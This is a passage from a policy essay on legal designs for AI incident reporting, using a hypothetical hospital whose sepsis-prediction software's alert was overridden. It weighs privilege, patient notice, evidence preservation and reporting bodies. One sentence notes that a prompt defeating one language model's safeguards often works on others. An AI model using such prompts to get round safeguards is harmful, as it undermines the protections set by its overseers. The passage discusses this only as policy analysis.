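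Deliberate lies are easier to exclude from protection, because a hospital knows whether it is lying. Kolt and colleagues also raise the possibility of penalties for negligent misreporting, but these could discourage early reports, made before anyone knows what happened. The Frontier Model Forum rightly notes that deadlines produce unreliable reports if they require conclusions before the company has finished its analysis. Wei and Heim suggest letting organisations send a short first report and amend it later. A hospital that first blamed the infection could then keep its protection by correcting the report once it found the overridden alert.

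### Telling the patient separately

The law could also require the hospital to tell the patient what happened, whether or not it reports the incident to an authority. In the sepsis case, a useful notice would mention the alert, the override and the change of threshold, and explain how to request the logs. The patient would then have much of what an unprotected report could have provided, though not the nurse's reasoning.

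Notifying the patient also gives the hospital less reason to hide the failure from the authority. Suppose notice raises the hospital's chance of paying damages from 10% to 40%. Sending the authority a protected report then adds little to its liability, so even a small penalty for concealment should be enough to make it report. But this works only if the hospital obeys the duty to notify. A hospital that hides the failure from the patient still has a 10% chance of paying, and a strong reason to hide it from the authority too. English and American hospitals' experience with duties of candour suggests that some would break the rule and others would never recognise that it applied.

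### When one flaw affects forty hospitals

Suppose the model has a flaw that lowers a patient's score after a breathing treatment even if the patient isn't improving, and that each hospital using the software misses one patient a year as a result. The June hospital can prevent one injury a year by changing its own practice and might prevent forty more by reporting the flaw, but it gets no benefit from preventing those forty. The provider could face forty more claims if other patients' lawyers obtained the report. If a privilege covers only the hospital, the provider still has a reason to discourage its customers from reporting.

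The warning may also need to reach people who use other products. The California report notes that models from different developers can share a vulnerability. For example, a prompt that defeats one language model's safeguards often works on others.

A single report rarely proves that a model is defective, so the lawyer for a patient injured by AI may need reports from dozens of hospitals. A lawyer whose client was injured by a slipped scalpel usually needs only one hospital's records. A privilege that protects every report also hides any pattern across hospitals, so it could disadvantage people injured by AI more than victims of more obvious mistakes.

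An authority can reduce this disadvantage to injured people by publishing the pattern without naming the hospitals. The California report suggests that agencies might share anonymised findings with other companies. If the authority published such findings more widely, the June patient could learn that forty hospitals had the same problem, and could argue that the provider knew of it from the date of publication. Readers could still identify the provider if only one company sold such a product.

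### Keeping the evidence

A right to the underlying facts is of little use if nobody has kept a record of them. The hospital's log records the scores and the override, but the provider may be the only one that knows which version of the model produced the scores and why they fell. A patient who sues only the hospital may have trouble getting that information.

Evidence of a flaw may also disappear before anyone looks for it. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 75 driverless-car incidents in the AI Incident Database, which relies on media reports, and found an average reporting delay of 170 days. A provider could update a model several times in that period, and fixing the flaw could destroy the evidence unless someone saved the old version.

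Dixon and Frase suggest an AI equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which might save a snapshot of a model's technical data, or information about its surroundings, during an incident. They acknowledge that companies may object, citing security and trade secrets. In the sepsis case, the snapshot would need to include the patient's data, each score, the model's version, the threshold and the override. GovAI's proposal to specify what data developers must preserve would cover the provider's part of this record. The hospital would need its own duty to record who changed the threshold, when and why.

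Even complete records may not show what caused the harm. The nurse might have overridden the alert at the old threshold too, and the patient might have become just as ill with prompt treatment. If the law required a report only once the hospital had established the cause, many incidents would go unreported. A duty to report as soon as the hospital has good reason to suspect a link would bring in more reports, but also more false suspicions. Hospitals would be more willing to report a suspicion if the law made clear that doing so wasn't an admission.

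### Would a duty to report invite lawsuits?

Some opponents of reporting duties worry that reports would create too much evidence. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, said that reporting could lead to litigation. He would limit reporting to critical incidents involving specific capabilities. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit that wants a national database, replied that good reporting reduces the risk of litigation, because a company that learns from incidents and makes improvements has evidence of its diligence.

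A record of past incidents helps a hospital that acted on them and hurts one that did nothing, so each argument applies to a different kind of hospital. A strong privilege could also remove the benefit Jeanmarie describes. H.R. 9477 bans the use of a developer's report in a case against that developer. Read literally, the ban would also stop the developer from using the report to show that it had been careful.

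Lawsuits over the reporting duty itself are a separate risk. The Progressive Policy Institute (2025) argues that letting private parties sue over breaches of AI rules leads to expensive cases about technical violations, some of which harmed nobody. Legislators can prevent these lawsuits by allowing only a public authority to enforce the duty. The institute would reserve private lawsuits for people seeking remedies for an injury, so its argument is no reason to block the June patient's claim.

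### The sepsis case under four laws

The table applies the same numbers to four simplified laws.

| | Who learns what? | What can the patient still prove? | Does the hospital gain by reporting? | Does the nurse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unprotected duty** | The authority and provider get a brief account | The whole case, with the report as evidence | If the penalty for concealment exceeds $3 million | Rarely |
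| **Protected duty** | The authority and provider get a fuller account, and other hospitals may get a warning | The facts, from logs, records and testimony | If the penalty for concealment exceeds $500,000 | If the protection also binds the employer and nursing board |
| **Voluntary confidential reporting** | The recipient gets what people choose to send, and other hospitals may get an anonymous lesson | The same facts, if the patient finds out that something went wrong | Only through benefits such as warnings from other hospitals | If the nurse trusts the recipient and expects action |
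| **Penalty waiver** | The regulator gets enough to qualify for the waiver | The whole case, with the report as evidence | If the waived fine exceeds $3 million | If the nursing board offers a waiver too |

An unprotected duty may help the patient less than it seems to, because the hospital decides what to write. It can report truthfully that the software raised an alert and a nurse overrode it, and leave out the April warning unless the form requires earlier concerns to be listed. The patient then gets a report in which the nurse appears to be at fault. The provider learns about the override, but not that its alerts had become so frequent that the hospital had changed the threshold.

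A duty to report incidents should produce better explanations if the reports are protected. In a survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from discovery. They may not act on that stated willingness, and being more likely to report doesn't mean reporting every error. Protection also gives a nurse no added reason to be candid if it doesn't cover the account written at the end of the shift.

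Voluntary confidential reporting gives the hospital no financial reason to report, even if the confidentiality is perfect. Kolt and colleagues suggest creating one by sharing safety information only with developers that contribute it. If forty-one hospitals formed a similar group, each could receive warnings from the other forty by sending its own. But a hospital that didn't contribute would miss those warnings, which would put its patients at greater risk.

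The penalty waiver has the same $3 million threshold as the unprotected duty because neither reduces the damages that may follow a report. Under an AI rule with a maximum fine of $1 million, a waiver alone wouldn't lead this hospital to report.

The same waiver could work well for the nurse, who rarely pays the damages and whose override is already in the software's log. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the nursing board will find out and suspend the nurse for 30 days. A waiver in return for an honest report would spare the nurse 24 days of suspension on average. It would not deprive the patient of any evidence, although the board would lose some of its power to punish carelessness. The hospital could still dismiss the nurse unless the law prevented that too.

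### Should the body that receives reports also punish?

The success of NASA's reporting system for pilots has led many people to favour sending incident reports to a body that has no power to punish. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposes a hub for voluntary reports of AI incidents, probably at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets standards but doesn't enforce them. It estimates that the hub would cost $10 million to $25 million a year. *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) also backs voluntary reporting to such a hub.

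Staff at the hub might pass incidents to the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, though Croxton and colleagues say the government should take steps to minimise retribution against organisations that report voluntarily. A hospital's lawyer would want those steps in the statute, because without a limit on how enforcers can use the reports, sending one to NIST could be almost as risky as sending it directly to the enforcers.

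A neutral recipient may not be enough to persuade companies to take part, either. NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies had joined by 2022, according to Wei and Heim. Some companies left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be much more willing to join, because they compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical data.

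Reporting to an enforcer can also improve safety. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari that found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity-theft complaints by an average of 10.1%. Companies may have improved their security because they expected consequences. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. These results concern stolen data and may not apply to medical software, but they suggest that an authority can be useful without giving up punishment.

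The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes a proposed industry-run system, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), for confidentially sharing AI security incidents and near misses. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that the alliance behind it has more than 120 members, including Nvidia and Cisco. Members would have 72 hours to notify customers of a credible data exposure, four business days to report an incident to the exchange and 30 days to publish a preliminary account, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

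CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, whose author once reported an airspace mistake to NASA, argues that confidential AI reports must lead to public lessons. The public account addresses that concern. But a private exchange can't create a legal privilege, and SAFE would leave existing legal duties in place, so a patient's lawyer could still demand a copy of whatever the hospital had sent.

A pilot can usually explain an altitude mistake to NASA's analysts without help, but in the sepsis case the nurse and hospital can't explain why the model's score fell. That requires the provider's logs, which the provider may refuse to share. The independent investigation agency that Dixon and Frase recommend could obtain them if it had the power to demand evidence, but it wouldn't need the power to fine anyone. Britain plans a similar arrangement for self-driving cars. A separate regulator could still punish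 the hospital or provider, but would have to build its case from the logs and its own interviews.

Separating these bodies makes the system harder to use. Wei and Heim note that American companies already face at least 45 cybersecurity reporting requirements from 22 federal agencies. A nurse shouldn't have to work out which office handles sepsis software. Wei and Heim point to the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes reports of pollution, railway accidents and other emergencies and forwards them to the right agency. An AI version would need strict rules on what it forwards. If it automatically sent the nurse's account to both the investigators and the nursing board, the separation wouldn't protect the nurse.

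McGregor advises governments to begin with AI security incidents, because companies have long shared information about software vulnerabilities, while records of harm could increase their liability. That may be the easiest system to establish, but it would leave out the sepsis case, in which nobody attacked the software, and most other failures that hospitals, employers and banks are likely to notice first.
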